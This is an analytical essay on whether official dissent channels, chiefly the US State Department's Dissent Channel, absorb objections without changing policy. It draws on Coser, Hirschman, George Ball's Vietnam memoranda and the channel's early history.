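# Official Dissent Channels as Safety Valves: When a Recorded Objection Changes Nothing

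## What the safety-valve charge says

A dissent channel is an approved procedure by which a subordinate records disagreement with a decision and normally goes on carrying it out. The principal is the person or body with authority to make that decision, such as a minister, secretary or president. The best-known example is the US State Department's Dissent Channel, created in the early 1970s. Other parts of the American government and the British civil service have their own procedures.

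The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the manual that governs American diplomats, allowed any employee with US citizenship to write to the Secretary of State about a substantive question of foreign policy. Contractors, retired staff and foreign employees could not use the channel. It was for people who thought a policy was wrong and could not get that view across in full, or in time, by ordinary means. Reports of fraud or lawbreaking went to the Inspector General instead. Employees needed no one's clearance to send a message. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the Secretary, had to acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Supervisors could not hold the dissent against an employee in an evaluation, and anyone who retaliated faced discipline. In 2026 the State Department still told staff that they could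 use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty".

Nothing in the 1998 rules suspended the disputed order while the author waited. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), lists four things diplomats do when they face a new order: follow it, ask for a post it does not affect, use the Dissent Channel, or resign. These overlap, since a diplomat can file and follow. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, tell dissenters who lose the argument to be ready to implement the policy or to take another path, which can mean a different portfolio or resignation. (Sara Berndt is a historian at the department, and Holly Holzer is a diplomat who used to oversee the channel. They are its defenders.)

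An invented case shows what usually happens. A fisheries minister decides to raise the herring quota in a bay. The biologist who runs the stock survey believes the herring will collapse within three years and has told her director so, without effect. She files a two-page objection through the ministry's dissent channel, and a planning office acknowledges it in two days. Seven weeks later, after she has issued most of the new licences herself, an official in that office replies that the minister has weighed her survey against jobs in the ports and that the quota stands.

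Critics think dissent channels are built to work more or less as safety valves. The historian Hannah Gurman argued in 2011 that the State Department's channel did more to "isolate, discipline, and contain dissent" than to advance what dissenters wanted. As Seth Offenbach summarised the argument in a review, officers who had registered a complaint felt mollified and kept their views from the public.

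### Coser's theory

The theory behind the charge comes from the sociologist Lewis Coser's *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). Coser observes that people in any social structure make rival claims to resources, prestige and power, and that no society lets all of them press those claims directly. Societies often deal with the leftover hostility through what he called safety-valve institutions, which let people vent it, frequently against a substitute target, without changing the relationship that caused it.

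The most important effect of a safety valve is to change the aim of a person with a grievance. That person begins by wanting the situation fixed. Coser wrote that, given a safety valve, the person "need no longer aim at reaching a solution" and can aim at releasing the tension instead. The person can achieve this new aim even if the situation stays the same.

Coser used this shift to separate realistic from nonrealistic conflict. In realistic conflict, people have a specific demand and fight whoever they think is blocking it. They will stop fighting if they find a better way to get what they want. A worker who wants a raise, for example, can strike, bargain or sue, but always has to deal with the employer. Nonrealistic conflict comes from the need to release tension. People fight for the sake of fighting and the opponent is replaceable, so a worker who only needs to shout can shout at a neighbour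 instead of the employer.

By this criterion, a dissent message looks realistic at least when it is written, because the biologist has a specific demand and addresses it to the ministry that can grant it. The safety-valve charge must therefore be that, after writing, she feels she has done her part and no longer aims to change the quota. A person still engaged in realistic conflict tries another means when the first one fails, so what objectors do after a refusal is useful evidence, though not conclusive. A biologist who stops may feel relieved, but she may also have changed her mind or think that the minister has the right to decide. Berndt and Holzer come close to Coser's distinction when they advise that an effective dissent aims to influence and not to give its author "the satisfaction of speaking out".

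Coser thought that safety valves only partly serve society and the individual. The structure survives but loses the chance to change itself as conditions change, and the individual gets only partial or momentary relief because the cause of the tension remains. He also hypothesized that the need for safety valves grows as a structure becomes more rigid, meaning that it allows less direct expression of antagonistic claims. On that view, an office where staff can argue with the boss in a meeting has little need for a safety valve. A busy dissent channel might then be a sign that staff can no longer object in ordinary ways, and an outsider can learn very little from the number of messages alone.

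Defenders can cite Coser too. He held that groups which tolerate and institutionalise conflict are more stable, because open conflict lets them remove the sources of dissatisfaction. Rigid systems that suppress conflict "smother a useful warning signal" and so raise the danger of a catastrophic breakdown. A protected right to dissent could be the sort of institution he was recommending. Whether a given channel is that or a safety valve depends on whether the organisation ever adjusts in response to the objections raised through it, which can be settled only by examining actual cases.

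### Voice and exit

To judge what a channel does, we also need to know what its users might have done without it. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's standard terms for these options. Voice is complaining while remaining a member or customer, in the hope of improving matters, and exit is leaving. Filing a dissent is a quieter form of voice than talking to a newspaper. Resigning is exit, and resigning with a public letter is both exit and voice.

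Looking back on his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had at first treated voice as a burden, because complaining takes time and effort, and exit as generally free of one. That fits a shopper changing brands, but nearly the reverse is true for a career official, who would lose a salary and perhaps a profession by leaving. A dissent channel makes one form of voice easy, since the official can write a protected memorandum in an evening. Hirschman also wrote that the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 made him reconsider his view of voice as a burden. If speaking up is sometimes rewarding in itself, an official could get much of the reward from filing, whatever happens to the policy, which is one way Coser's displacement of the goal could occur.

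Voice that demands little of the speaker may also be weak. Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay on Hirschman's book, retells one of its examples, in which eighteenth-century rulers learned to listen to bankers because the bankers could back their complaints with the threat of taking their money abroad. A principal who knows that everyone who files a dissent will stay and comply faces no such threat and can read the messages without urgency.

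Leaving is not necessarily the stronger protest. The political theorist Brito Vieira points out that silent, selective exit can also work as a safety valve, because it relieves the organisation of pressure from dissenting voices. The fisheries minister might therefore be pleased if the biologist left.

### Four claims that can come apart

People who call dissent channels safety valves tend to treat four claims as one: absorption, cover, deflection and ritual. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

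Absorption is the claim that a channel turns disagreement into a document that officials receive, answer and file. The claim would gain support if replies mostly restated existing policy, if they came from an office with no power over the decision, and if nobody with that power did anything different afterwards. It would lose support if filings regularly led to new analysis, a meeting with the principal or an amended instruction that could be traced to the objection. The State Department's 1998 rules provide some evidence for each side. Policy Planning had to send copies at once to the Secretary and several of the most senior officials, which counts against the claim. But the deadlines covered only the acknowledgement and the reply, and although the rules mentioned "serious, high-level review", they included no step at which anyone had to reopen the decision.

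Both sides have limited evidence about outcomes. The Congressional Research Service looked at the few messages that had become public and concluded that they rarely affected policy. It named one apparent exception, a 1992 dissent on Bosnia that some credit with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later. Berndt and Holzer respond that dissents have prompted policy reviews, changed policies and shifted timetables. They can see far more of the evidence, since the department's retired files hold 404 messages, but the recent messages are still classified and Berndt and Holzer describe the effects in general terms. The public sample is probably skewed as well, because a diplomat whose dissent quietly succeeded has little reason to leak it.

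Cover is protection from blame. It lets the official say "I objected" and the principal say "I heard all sides". Evidence for it would be principals who cite the channel when critics attack a decision, or officials who point to their filings after a failure, in either case with some success. A written objection that later surfaced and made the principal's position worse would be evidence against it. Under the State Department's secrecy rules, only a short list of officials could see a message or learn who wrote it, so the text could seldom embarrass anyone, while a Secretary could praise the channel in public at any time. Gurman, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), accuses the Nixon administration of doing this by presenting the channel to the public as a way to give rank-and-file diplomats more influence. Some cover is deserved. An official who warned of a disaster in writing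 is less to blame for it than a colleague who said nothing, although not much less if both then helped to bring it about.

The deflection claim is that having a channel makes people less likely to resign, refuse or speak in public. James Thomson, who served in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described something similar in his "domesticated dissenters", doubters whose colleagues made them so welcome that they stopped being a threat. Deflection is the hardest of the four claims to test, because it concerns what people would have done without a channel. Good evidence would come from comparing similar offices with and without a channel, or the same office before and after it got one. Testimony from officials who had a resignation letter ready and filed a dissent instead would also help. The claim would fail if resignations and public objections were just as common with a channel as without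 one.

Individual counterexamples are weaker evidence against the charge than they seem. The Congressional Research Service notes that Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown all sent dissent messages about the Iraq war and resigned anyway. But people who feel strongly enough to file are also the most likely to quit, so one would expect filers to leave more often than their colleagues even if the channel held some of them back. A more direct reason to take deflection seriously is that the State Department requires review of employees' public communications but exempts views sent through its internal dissent channel. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026), the department has since expanded the types of communication subject to that review. Each such change makes the internal channel easier to use by comparison.

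The last claim is that the objections are ritual. A ritual objection is one that an official puts on record but that could not have affected the decision, whatever it said, if everything else had stayed the same. The biologist's objection was not ritual if the minister would have cut the quota had her memorandum proved that the ministry counted the same shoal twice. In that case, he or someone he trusted read what she actually wrote, and it was not good enough. Her objection was ritual if he had already promised the quota to the ports and would have kept it despite any proof, however courteously he replied.

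This is why rejection by itself proves little. Courts reject half the arguments they hear, and people don't conclude that the hearings are a sham. A reversal doesn't prove influence either, since the minister might have cut the quota because a neighbouring country complained. Better evidence is whether the principal had already committed, whether anyone with authority read the message, and whether other objections in the same channel succeeded on their merits. If a few did, the rest at least had a chance. Ritual also differs from absorption, which describes how an organisation usually handles written objections, so a channel can absorb nine out of ten and still not be a ritual for the tenth.

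By contrast, an objection is decision-relevant if it changes the choice, its terms, its timing, or its consequences for the principal. In the herring case, the minister might drop the increase, keep it but order a new survey after one season, or put it off until the spawning figures arrive. Or he might go ahead as planned but have to sign a public statement that he had overruled his own scientist. The quota would then be the same, but the objection would have made the decision harder for the minister to make, because the record would expose him instead of giving him cover.

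Ordinary office procedure sometimes passes this test more easily than a special channel. When two State Department offices cannot agree on a proposed action, the department's clearance rules require the office in charge to give their common superior the other office's dissenting memorandum before the final decision. Employees who use the Dissent Channel have no such guarantee about timing.

### How much a filing has to achieve

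Absorption and deflection together determine whether a channel strengthens or weakens objection, and a small calculation shows how. Its numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that the effects add together.

Suppose 100 officials object to a policy. Without a dissent channel, 10 of them go public, and each adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the principal reverses the decision, for a total of 10 points. With a channel, only 4 go public, adding 4 points, and 40 file objections through the channel. To match the original total, the filings must add the other 6 points, or 0.15 points each. If they add less, the channel weakens objection overall.

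That is a low bar in one respect, since a filing needs less than a sixth of the force of a public protest. The bar is low because there are so many filings. Even if all six of the people who no longer go public file instead, the other 34 filings come from officials who would never have gone public. For an objector, these extra filings are the channel's main advantage, and critics who look only at the missing resignations overlook them. But if filings achieve nothing, the channel cuts the chance of reversal from 10 points to 4, however many people file. If the channel deflects no one and all 10 still go public, any positive *f* is a gain.

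Each filing has to contribute more if the principal can answer critics by pointing to the channel. Suppose that this reduces the effect of each public objection to 0.8 points. The four public objectors then contribute 3.2, and each filing has to supply 0.17 to make up the difference. Assuming that the effects of filings add up also favors the channel, and this probably matters, because forty memoranda with the same argument are unlikely to have forty times the effect of one. The same problem applies to public objections, but less so when there are only ten.

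### The case for having a channel

The calculation measures the force of objection, and defenders would say that this is the wrong thing to maximise. They are concerned first with information, because principals need bad news and subordinates have good reason to soften it. In Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel*, a retired diplomat values the channel because it can alert senior officials to problems that others have overlooked or buried. The diplomat never used it in a 40-year career, and sometimes changed policy by other bureaucratic means. Berndt and Holzer write that most dissent in the department happens, and should happen, in meetings, memos and conversations. If they are right, the channel mainly carries disagreements that ordinary argument failed to settle, so one would expect a low success rate.

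They also claim effects that a count of reversals would miss, such as a dissent that changed nothing at the time but influenced how leaders approached the same problem years later. This is plausible but very hard to check, and people can use it to excuse almost any failure. It therefore deserves weight only where someone can name the later decision that the dissent influenced.

The other argument is that an elected government is entitled to hear an official's objection, reject it and expect the work to go ahead. Voters do not choose fisheries biologists, and an official whose objection always prevailed would hold a veto that nobody had granted. A dissent channel gives the expert a hearing but leaves the decision with the person who answers for it at an election. Experts can also be wrong, and a channel that weakened mistaken objections would benefit the public.

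Most critics could accept all of this and still object to the secrecy. A minister's right to overrule officials comes from the voters, who can judge how the minister used it only if they learn that the warning existed. Berndt and Holzer reply that candour depends on confidentiality, and that a leaked dissent becomes a political weapon against its authors or senior officials. Both points seem partly correct, but they conflict, because the privacy that encourages an official to write frankly also lets a principal ignore the message with few consequences.

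## George Ball and the official doubters on Vietnam

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, objected to the Vietnam War confidentially. He was Under Secretary of State from November 1961 to the end of September 1966, and in his last two years there he sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum against escalation every few weeks. Johnson read the memoranda and called meetings to argue about them, but the war still grew. Ball had no formal procedure for dissent, since the State Department created its Dissent Channel only later, after staff protests over the same war. But James Thomson, who watched him from the White House staff, made him the leading example of a domesticated dissenter.

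### What Ball argued and what Johnson decided

Ball had heard the case for the war before, as a lawyer for French government agencies while France was losing its own war in Indochina. He remembered French officials citing body counts and one plan after another that would win with a little more effort. In November 1961, when two of President Kennedy's advisers proposed sending combat troops, Ball told Kennedy that 300,000 Americans would be in the paddies and jungles within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy. Ball later told an interviewer that he dropped the subject because Kennedy had been so emphatic.

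After his warning, Ball let the matter drop for a long time. *Account of an unlikely return* counts 25 meetings on Vietnam that he attended with Kennedy without repeating it, and suggests he kept quiet to avoid becoming isolated. In August 1963, as acting secretary, Ball approved a cable telling the embassy in Saigon that Washington would not discourage generals who were plotting against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. A year later he lobbied senators for the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force.

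Ball's sustained dissent began that autumn with a memorandum of about 75 pages, dated 5 October 1964. In *Interview I*, an oral history for Johnson's presidential library, Ball (1971) described getting up at three or four in the morning to dictate it because he could not trust the job to his staff. He challenged every assumption behind the policy and set out a plan for leaving. He sent copies to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. They spent two Saturday afternoons on it, and McNamara was horrified that anyone had put such things on paper.

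Johnson was running for election, so Ball did not press the memorandum on him. After the election, Ball gave it to Bill Moyers, a presidential aide, who passed it to Johnson. In 1971 Ball thought this had happened around the start of January 1965, but his later memoir puts it in late February, after American planes had begun bombing North Vietnam. Johnson said he had read it twice, and he wanted to debate it.

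From then on Ball wrote against each new proposal. In April 1965, when Johnson was considering more troops, Ball said there might be an opening for a settlement, and Johnson gave him until the end of the afternoon to put it in writing. Ball and Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, then spent two weeks developing the idea into a plan for the South Vietnamese government to carry out. Senior diplomats in Saigon thought it would be awkward even to raise the plan with that government, and it went no further.

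The largest decision came in July, when American commanders wanted 44 battalions, 34 of them American. According to the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)*, Ball proposed holding the American force at the 72,000 men already authorised, sharply restricting their combat role, and negotiating with Hanoi over a coalition government in Saigon. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) argued for accepting a smaller loss before more troops went in. Once American troops took heavy casualties, he wrote, the country could not stop short of its full objectives without humiliation, and he thought humiliation more likely than success.

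Ball made this case directly to Johnson on 21 July. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, handwritten by the presidential aide Jack Valenti, show Johnson asking whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan for another 200,000 troops. Ball predicted a "perilous voyage" but said he was committed if the decision was to go ahead. Johnson asked for an alternative. Ball said the United States could take its losses, let the Saigon government fall and negotiate, which would probably end in a Communist takeover. Johnson wanted to discuss this fully, but Ball said he had already had his day in court. Johnson insisted, and they met again that afternoon.

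Ball brought a chart comparing casualties in the Korean War with public support for it. He doubted that a Western army could beat guerrillas in a jungle, and he suggested making demands that the Saigon government would refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. Johnson told McNamara and General Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to think hard about the problem of fighting in the jungle. But he also asked whether allies would see America as a paper tiger and think it had broken the word of three presidents. Ball replied that losing to guerrillas would be a worse blow. Bundy, Rusk and Henry Cabot Lodge, the incoming ambassador to Saigon, then argued against him, and nobody in the room took his side.

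A week later Johnson announced that he was raising the force from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow as needed. Ball kept writing, and early in 1966, in a *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he warned that resuming the bombing after a pause would probably lead to war with China. Johnson resumed the bombing. That summer Ball tried and failed to stop air strikes on the oil depots at Haiphong, and at the end of September he left office.

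### Thomson's explanation

Thomson had worked on East Asia at the State Department and on Bundy's staff. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he found that many of the government's doubters had been neutralised by colleagues who made them feel at home. He attributed this to the dissenters' wish to stay in government and the colleagues' wish for a clear conscience.

Thomson wrote that the others encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate and, as the war escalated, asked him from time to time to give his view. Ball, Thomson assumed, felt good because he had fought for what was right, and the others felt good because they had given the dovish option a full hearing. There was little unpleasantness, and the group stayed together. Moyers got similar treatment. Johnson reportedly greeted him at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too felt a considerable sense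 of dignity when his own boss called him his favourite dove.

Coser's safety valve mainly relieves the person with the grievance. In Thomson's version, the people who overrule the dissenter also get relief, so both sides have a reason for him to keep attending.

Johnson called Ball "my devil's advocate", but Ball rejected the label. He said that he believed every word and would not otherwise have sat up dictating until three in the morning. This is convincing about his sincerity, but it does not really answer Thomson. The arrangement Thomson described requires a sincere dissenter, because hearing out someone who was only pretending to disagree would do little for anyone's conscience.

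Thomson's other idea, the effectiveness trap, explains why doubters keep quiet and stay in their jobs. Officials prize their "effectiveness", a reputation made up of training, style and connections, and they dread hearing that a colleague is starting to lose his. So an official gives way on today's issue to keep his influence over tomorrow's, when he faces the same choice again. Thomson saw men of wealth and secure reputation do this as readily as the young. Resigning was harder still, because an American official, unlike a British minister, has no seat in a legislature to go back to, and by staying he might at least prevent a few bad things.

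Ball described doing much the same thing, though as a tactic. Ball (1971), in *Interview II*, warned that his memoranda would mislead anyone who read them out of order, because the later ones accept steps he had opposed in the earlier ones. Johnson had already taken those steps, and Ball thought he would lose all credibility if he fought them again. He also said his view grew less persuasive with time, since colleagues could answer that it was now too late to get out. Together, these remarks show the problem with saving influence for later, since each concession Ball made to protect his influence also weakened it.

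The White House also used officials who kept their doubts private to absorb protests from outside the government, because they were good at answering critics. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, whom he considered a brilliant and humane doubter, spent three quarters of his working day drafting replies to important critics and receiving delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself met members of Women Strike for Peace. Both men had orders to keep such people away from the busy men who made policy. In 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

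### Hirschman on the predictable objector

In the last part of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman took up Thomson's essay to ask why officials who thought the war a disaster did not resign in protest. Thomson had argued that giving doubters an official role kept people comfortable. Hirschman added that the role also weakens the dissenter, because everyone knows in advance what he will say and can discount it.

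An objection is less informative when it comes from an adviser who objects to almost everything, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all proposals are bad. If one adviser objects to 90 per cent of the bad proposals and 20 per cent of the good ones, his objection raises the chance that a proposal is bad from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent. If another adviser objects to 90 per cent of both kinds, his objection leaves the chance at 50 per cent. Johnson seems to have seen Ball as the second kind of adviser. He would ask Ball for the case against a proposal "because I know you will", and he complained that Ball would oppose ending any bombing pause, however long it had lasted.

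This seems true of the fact that an adviser objected, but less true of his reasons. Johnson would challenge what Ball had written on page nine and then on page fourteen, without looking at the text, and he would not have done that with a document he had discounted. The position is also somewhat unfair, because if every escalation was a mistake, an adviser who was both right and honest had to object every time, which made him predictable.

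Hirschman's second point was that the official dissenter is heard on condition that he stays on the team, which means giving up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. Ball's conduct on 21 July fits this closely. He promised to support the decision before setting out his alternative, so Johnson knew as he listened that he could reject it without losing Ball's support.

Hirschman also explained why such people stay when the policy gets worse. Unlike a customer who gives up a bad product, an official who leaves the government can't escape the policy, because he and his children still live in the country that is fighting the war. And the more dangerous the policy becomes, the more important it seems to have a sensible person involved in the decisions.

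John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence who had serious private doubts about the war, apparently saw the disadvantage of being labelled a doubter. When he offered Thomson a job in 1966, Thomson warned him that he was a thorough peacenik. McNaughton asked whether people outside knew. According to Thomson (1971, *Interview I*), he said that his office needed peaceniks, "but not if they're known as peaceniks".

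Events in 1967 and 1968 offer a rough test of Hirschman's argument about predictability. Johnson sometimes consulted a group of elder statesmen known as the Wise Men. Ball, by then out of government, attended their November 1967 meeting and gave what he called his customary dissent, but no one agreed with him. In March 1968 he said much the same to a similar group, and by then several former hawks had changed their minds. Bundy told Johnson that he now agreed with George Ball, something he had never expected to say. Ball thought Acheson's reversal shook Johnson most. Soon afterwards Johnson cut back the bombing and announced he would not run for reelection.

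Hirschman's theory predicts that a surprising objector will have more influence than a familiar one, and he did. But the Communists' Tet offensive had come in between, and the group had heard much gloomier briefings, so the news that led him to object may have mattered more than the surprise of his objection.

### Cover and delay

Thomson's account implies that Johnson wanted Ball there as proof that he had heard the other side. The best-known evidence is a memorandum that Bundy sent the president on 1 July 1965. Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews report in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* that Bundy suggested Johnson would want to "listen hard" to Ball and "then reject his proposal". This makes the hearing sound staged, but an adviser who disagreed with Ball might honestly have recommended the same thing. The memorandum also shows Bundy's thinking, which may not have been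 Johnson's.

Johnson's telephone call to McNamara the next morning, however, shows that he was weighing the proposals seriously. He said that reading them all had depressed him, and asked whether even an all-out effort could give any assurance of winning. Ball had written the day before that nobody could give him that assurance, though Johnson may have reached the question on his own.

By 21 July the hearing was closer to a ritual. Four days earlier McNamara's deputy had cabled him that Johnson's current intention was to approve the battalions. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, later recalled that Johnson met McNamara and Rusk privately on the 21st, just before the session at which Ball made his case. Johnson could still have changed his mind, and he asked good questions. But Ball had already made his best arguments several times, and he would have needed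 an extraordinary one to win that afternoon.

Hearing Ball gave Johnson little public cover, because the public was not supposed to know that Ball disagreed. Before Johnson arrived on 21 July, Bundy proposed that Rusk follow the president's speech with a statement of total unanimity. Johnson was very upset when the columnist Joseph Alsop learned of the October memorandum and wrote about it. Ball believed that the White House then spread the word that he was only arguing the other side as a sort of institutional duty. If so, the devil's advocate label was useful mainly for explaining away a dissent that had leaked. At the time, the hearings gave Johnson and his advisers reassurance among themselves.

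Johnson and Bundy treated written objections as potentially harmful. Bundy told one aide to write out ideas for peace talks by hand so that no copy would exist. Johnson once spent at least an hour and a half going through a paper of Ball's on where escalation would lead, then handed it back, which he had never done before. The paper never entered the presidential files. The Pentagon Papers exposed Ball's dissent in 1971, more than two years after Johnson left office, and Ball briefly became a hero to opponents of the war.

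Ball said of his efforts, "I think I slowed the process." He said that on two or three occasions Johnson ended a meeting by telling McNamara and Bundy that George was right and that they would not take the proposed step. They took it a couple of weeks later, as pressure built up. Those objections therefore affected decisions, but a few two-week delays were a small result for two years of work, and the evidence for them is Ball's memory.

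Longer delays are harder to credit to Ball. Thomson remembered Johnson agonising over a recommendation to bomb the North from 1 December 1964 until early February. If Ball's memoir has the date right, Johnson had not yet seen the October memorandum, although he may have known Ball's views from meetings. Ball himself described Johnson as reluctant and dragged along by events, which suggests that the president hesitated on his own account. The limits Ball proposed, such as the ceiling of 72,000 men, did not last beyond July.

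Ball's memoranda may have had a slower effect through their other readers. Moyers told Ball that the October memorandum began his own change of mind. In mid-1965 Ball lent the whole set to Clark Clifford, a lawyer close to Johnson. As Defense Secretary in 1968, Clifford got the president to call the Wise Men together, and the memoranda may have influenced that decision. But Ball lent them to Clifford because Clifford had just told Johnson that the war would destroy his administration, so at most they strengthened an opinion he already held.

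### Whether he should have resigned

Some critics say that Ball should have resigned in 1965 instead of letting the White House use him as its token dove. Ball answered that he always got a hearing, that he would probably have quit if Johnson had shut him out of meetings, and that without him nobody at the top would have urged restraint. He estimated that Vietnam took up no more than a tenth of his time, so resigning over it would have meant giving up his work on Europe, Cyprus and the Congo. Staying also let him open secret contacts with Hanoi, though these came to nothing.

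Thomson conceded part of this, writing that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. That seems fair, but the critics have in mind a different alternative, in which Ball resigns in July 1965 and tells the newspapers why. On 2 July Johnson was worrying to McNamara about sceptical senators and whether he could have "united support here at home". A public resignation by the second-ranking official at the State Department would have undermined that support. It might not have stopped the war, since Johnson feared attacks from the hawkish right even more, but it would probably have hurt him more than another memorandum did.

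Three admiring historians, James Bill, David DiLeo and David Barrett, think that Johnson took Ball's warnings seriously, according to a review of Bill's biography of Ball on History Cooperative. Bill adds that Johnson wanted alternatives for action that Ball had no time to provide. This is hard to reconcile with the troop ceiling and plan for talks that Ball had given him in July 1965. The reviewer also points out that Ball, like McNamara, kept supporting the war in public after concluding that it was futile, and that the two men defended themselves in similar terms. In *No Good Choices*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Francis Bator, who worked for Johnson, rejects the idea that advisers controlled the president. If Bator is right, Ball might not have changed the policy even by persuading the other advisers.

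Historians also disagree about Ball's consistency. DiLeo told The American Conservative that Ball was "very consistent" from the outset. Mattox's contributor calls his protest "too little, too late", citing his silence in meetings under Kennedy and his part in the events of 1963 and 1964. The second view fits the record better for the years before October 1964, and Ball's own reasoning strengthens the criticism. He argued that every soldier and every promise made it harder to leave, which implies that his objections would have been most useful in those earlier years, when he was not making them.

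## The State Department's Dissent Channel, 1970 to 1984

George Ball argued against the Vietnam War in private and almost alone. In the spring of 1970, when American troops invaded Cambodia, a large group of younger officials protested in a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers. Someone leaked the letter to the press while it was still circulating for signatures. According to Berndt and Holzer, President Richard Nixon called U. Alexis Johnson, the under secretary for political affairs, in the middle of the night and told him to fire the signers immediately.

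Sources disagree on how many people signed the letter. Hannah Gurman, in The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, gives 20. The journalist Kai Bird gives 50, and Berndt and Holzer more than 50. According to a footnote in the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, part of the State Department's official record, more than 250 employees of the department and other foreign affairs agencies signed on 8 May. The largest figure has the best support, because one of the two men on that call, which took place a month after the letter, also put the number at 250. The smaller figures may count only career diplomats, or only the signatures on an early copy. Berndt and Holzer also date the letter to November 1970, which must be a mistake, since Nixon was already complaining about the signers in May.

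Haldeman (1970), Nixon's chief of staff, recorded one of these complaints in the *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*. On 14 May Nixon told Rogers and Johnson that if they did nothing he could no longer trust the Foreign Service. They answered that the signers were a small, mostly junior group and had apologised. The meeting ended without a decision, and Haldeman grumbled that this was another threat with no follow-up.

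At least one signer did suffer for it. In June Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told the head of the US Information Agency that Nixon thought someone should "walk the plank". The agency head replied that he was already sending one of his officers, a youth adviser who had been about to start university study, to an obscure post in Latin America.

### From a leaked letter to a procedure

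The department had begun to reorganise itself before the invasion of Cambodia. In January 1970 William Macomber, the under secretary for administration, set up 13 task forces, which produced more than 500 recommendations by November. One was that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement. The Cambodia letter probably made that recommendation more urgent, but it was not the only reason for the channel.

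Sources disagree about the founding date because the department built the channel in stages. In February 1971 a management bulletin gave officers the right to dissent from a report or recommendation, but did not name a channel, specify a recipient or require anyone to respond. A cable in November 1971 gave the first instructions for submitting a dissent and stressed that it should stay "in-house", at least at first. In April 1972 the department officially created the Dissent Channel and put the Policy Planning Staff in charge.

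Most accounts credit Secretary of State William Rogers with creating the Dissent Channel in 1971. But Amann (2016) pointed out in *Dean Rusk and the dissent channel* that a memorial in one of the department's own publications credited Dean Rusk, who had left office in January 1969. In 1967, Rusk had instead founded the Open Forum, a volunteer association of younger officers who were supposed to bring new or alternative views into policy debates.

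The Open Forum's chairperson objected to the November 1971 instructions because they did not require the department to act on a dissent. The Forum wanted a named office that would send each message to a few senior officials and respond to the message's recommendations. The 1972 procedure named an office and required a response, but it did not require anyone to reconsider the policy. The office could therefore meet its obligation by explaining why nothing needed to change.

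In 1974 someone at the embassy in Honduras used the channel to report that members of Congress had asked embassy staff to do illegal things, such as smuggle gemstones in the diplomatic pouch and find them female companions. Policy Planning replied that the current guidance on congressional travel was adequate, according to History News Network's *Department of State’s Dissent Channel Revealed*.

Sources also differ about the first message. Kopp, in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, says it was an April 1971 telegram from the consulate in Dacca, which protested Washington's silence while the Pakistani army massacred Bengalis. Bird (1984), in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, names a 1972 cable by Jack Perry against the bombing of North Vietnam. The answer depends on whether one starts from the right to dissent or from the formal procedure. Bird found no messages in 1971 and four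 in 1972, while Berndt and Holzer count five across both years, so the extra one is probably the Dacca telegram.

### One message through the rules

In 1980 David Trask, the State Department's chief historian, sent a dissent message. His successors later used the files to reconstruct its path in the Office of the Historian's *No Policy Issue Can Be of Comparable Importance*. That path can usefully be compared with the department's 1998 rules, though some details of the procedure may have changed by then.

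Trask's office published the official documentary history of American foreign policy. That spring, senior officials ordered a second security review of almost two dozen compilations that had passed, or nearly passed, their first. Trask fought the order in memoranda and asked the assistant secretary above him to take up the case, but he declined. The rules expected Trask to try such ordinary means first, since they reserved the Dissent Channel for views that an employee could not get across any other way. Policy Planning could reject a message that did not qualify.

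On 11 June Trask sent his dissent to Anthony Lake, the director of Policy Planning. As an American employee in Washington, he needed no clearance. An officer abroad did not need the ambassador's agreement either, but the ambassador or a deputy had to authorise the transmission. The officer's boss would therefore normally learn of the message before the Secretary did.

Under the 1998 rules, Policy Planning had to send copies to the Secretary, the deputy secretary, the under secretary for political affairs, the department's executive secretary and the chair of the Open Forum. The director could add other senior officials, with due regard for the author's wishes. Trask asked Lake to keep his message away from the management bureau and the declassification centre, the two offices he was complaining about, but Lake's staff sent it to both. They may have had a good reason, because it is hard to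 answer a complaint about an office without hearing its side. Still, their decision suggests that the limits on circulation did more to keep dissents from the press than from the author's opponents inside the department.

Policy Planning also drafted the reply, and by 1998 it had to clear the text with the chair of the Open Forum. Elaine Morton, a member of Lake's staff, coordinated the answer to Trask, who kept sending her memoranda through the summer. In one, he called the case for the review the most ridiculous smoke screen he had ever seen. The second review continued in the meantime.

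Early in October David Newsom, the under secretary for political affairs, held a meeting on an appeal that Trask's office had made through ordinary channels against cuts to one compilation. After questioning both sides closely, Newsom kept most of the disputed documents secret but agreed with Trask that papers on NATO military planning could be released, subject to a further consultation. Lake replied to the dissent after that meeting, at least 16 weeks after Trask had filed it. The 1998 rules set a normal limit of 60 working days, and Bird gives 30 days for the early 1980s. Lake praised the series as central to open government but called the second review proper. The department's historians describe his reply as a total rejection.

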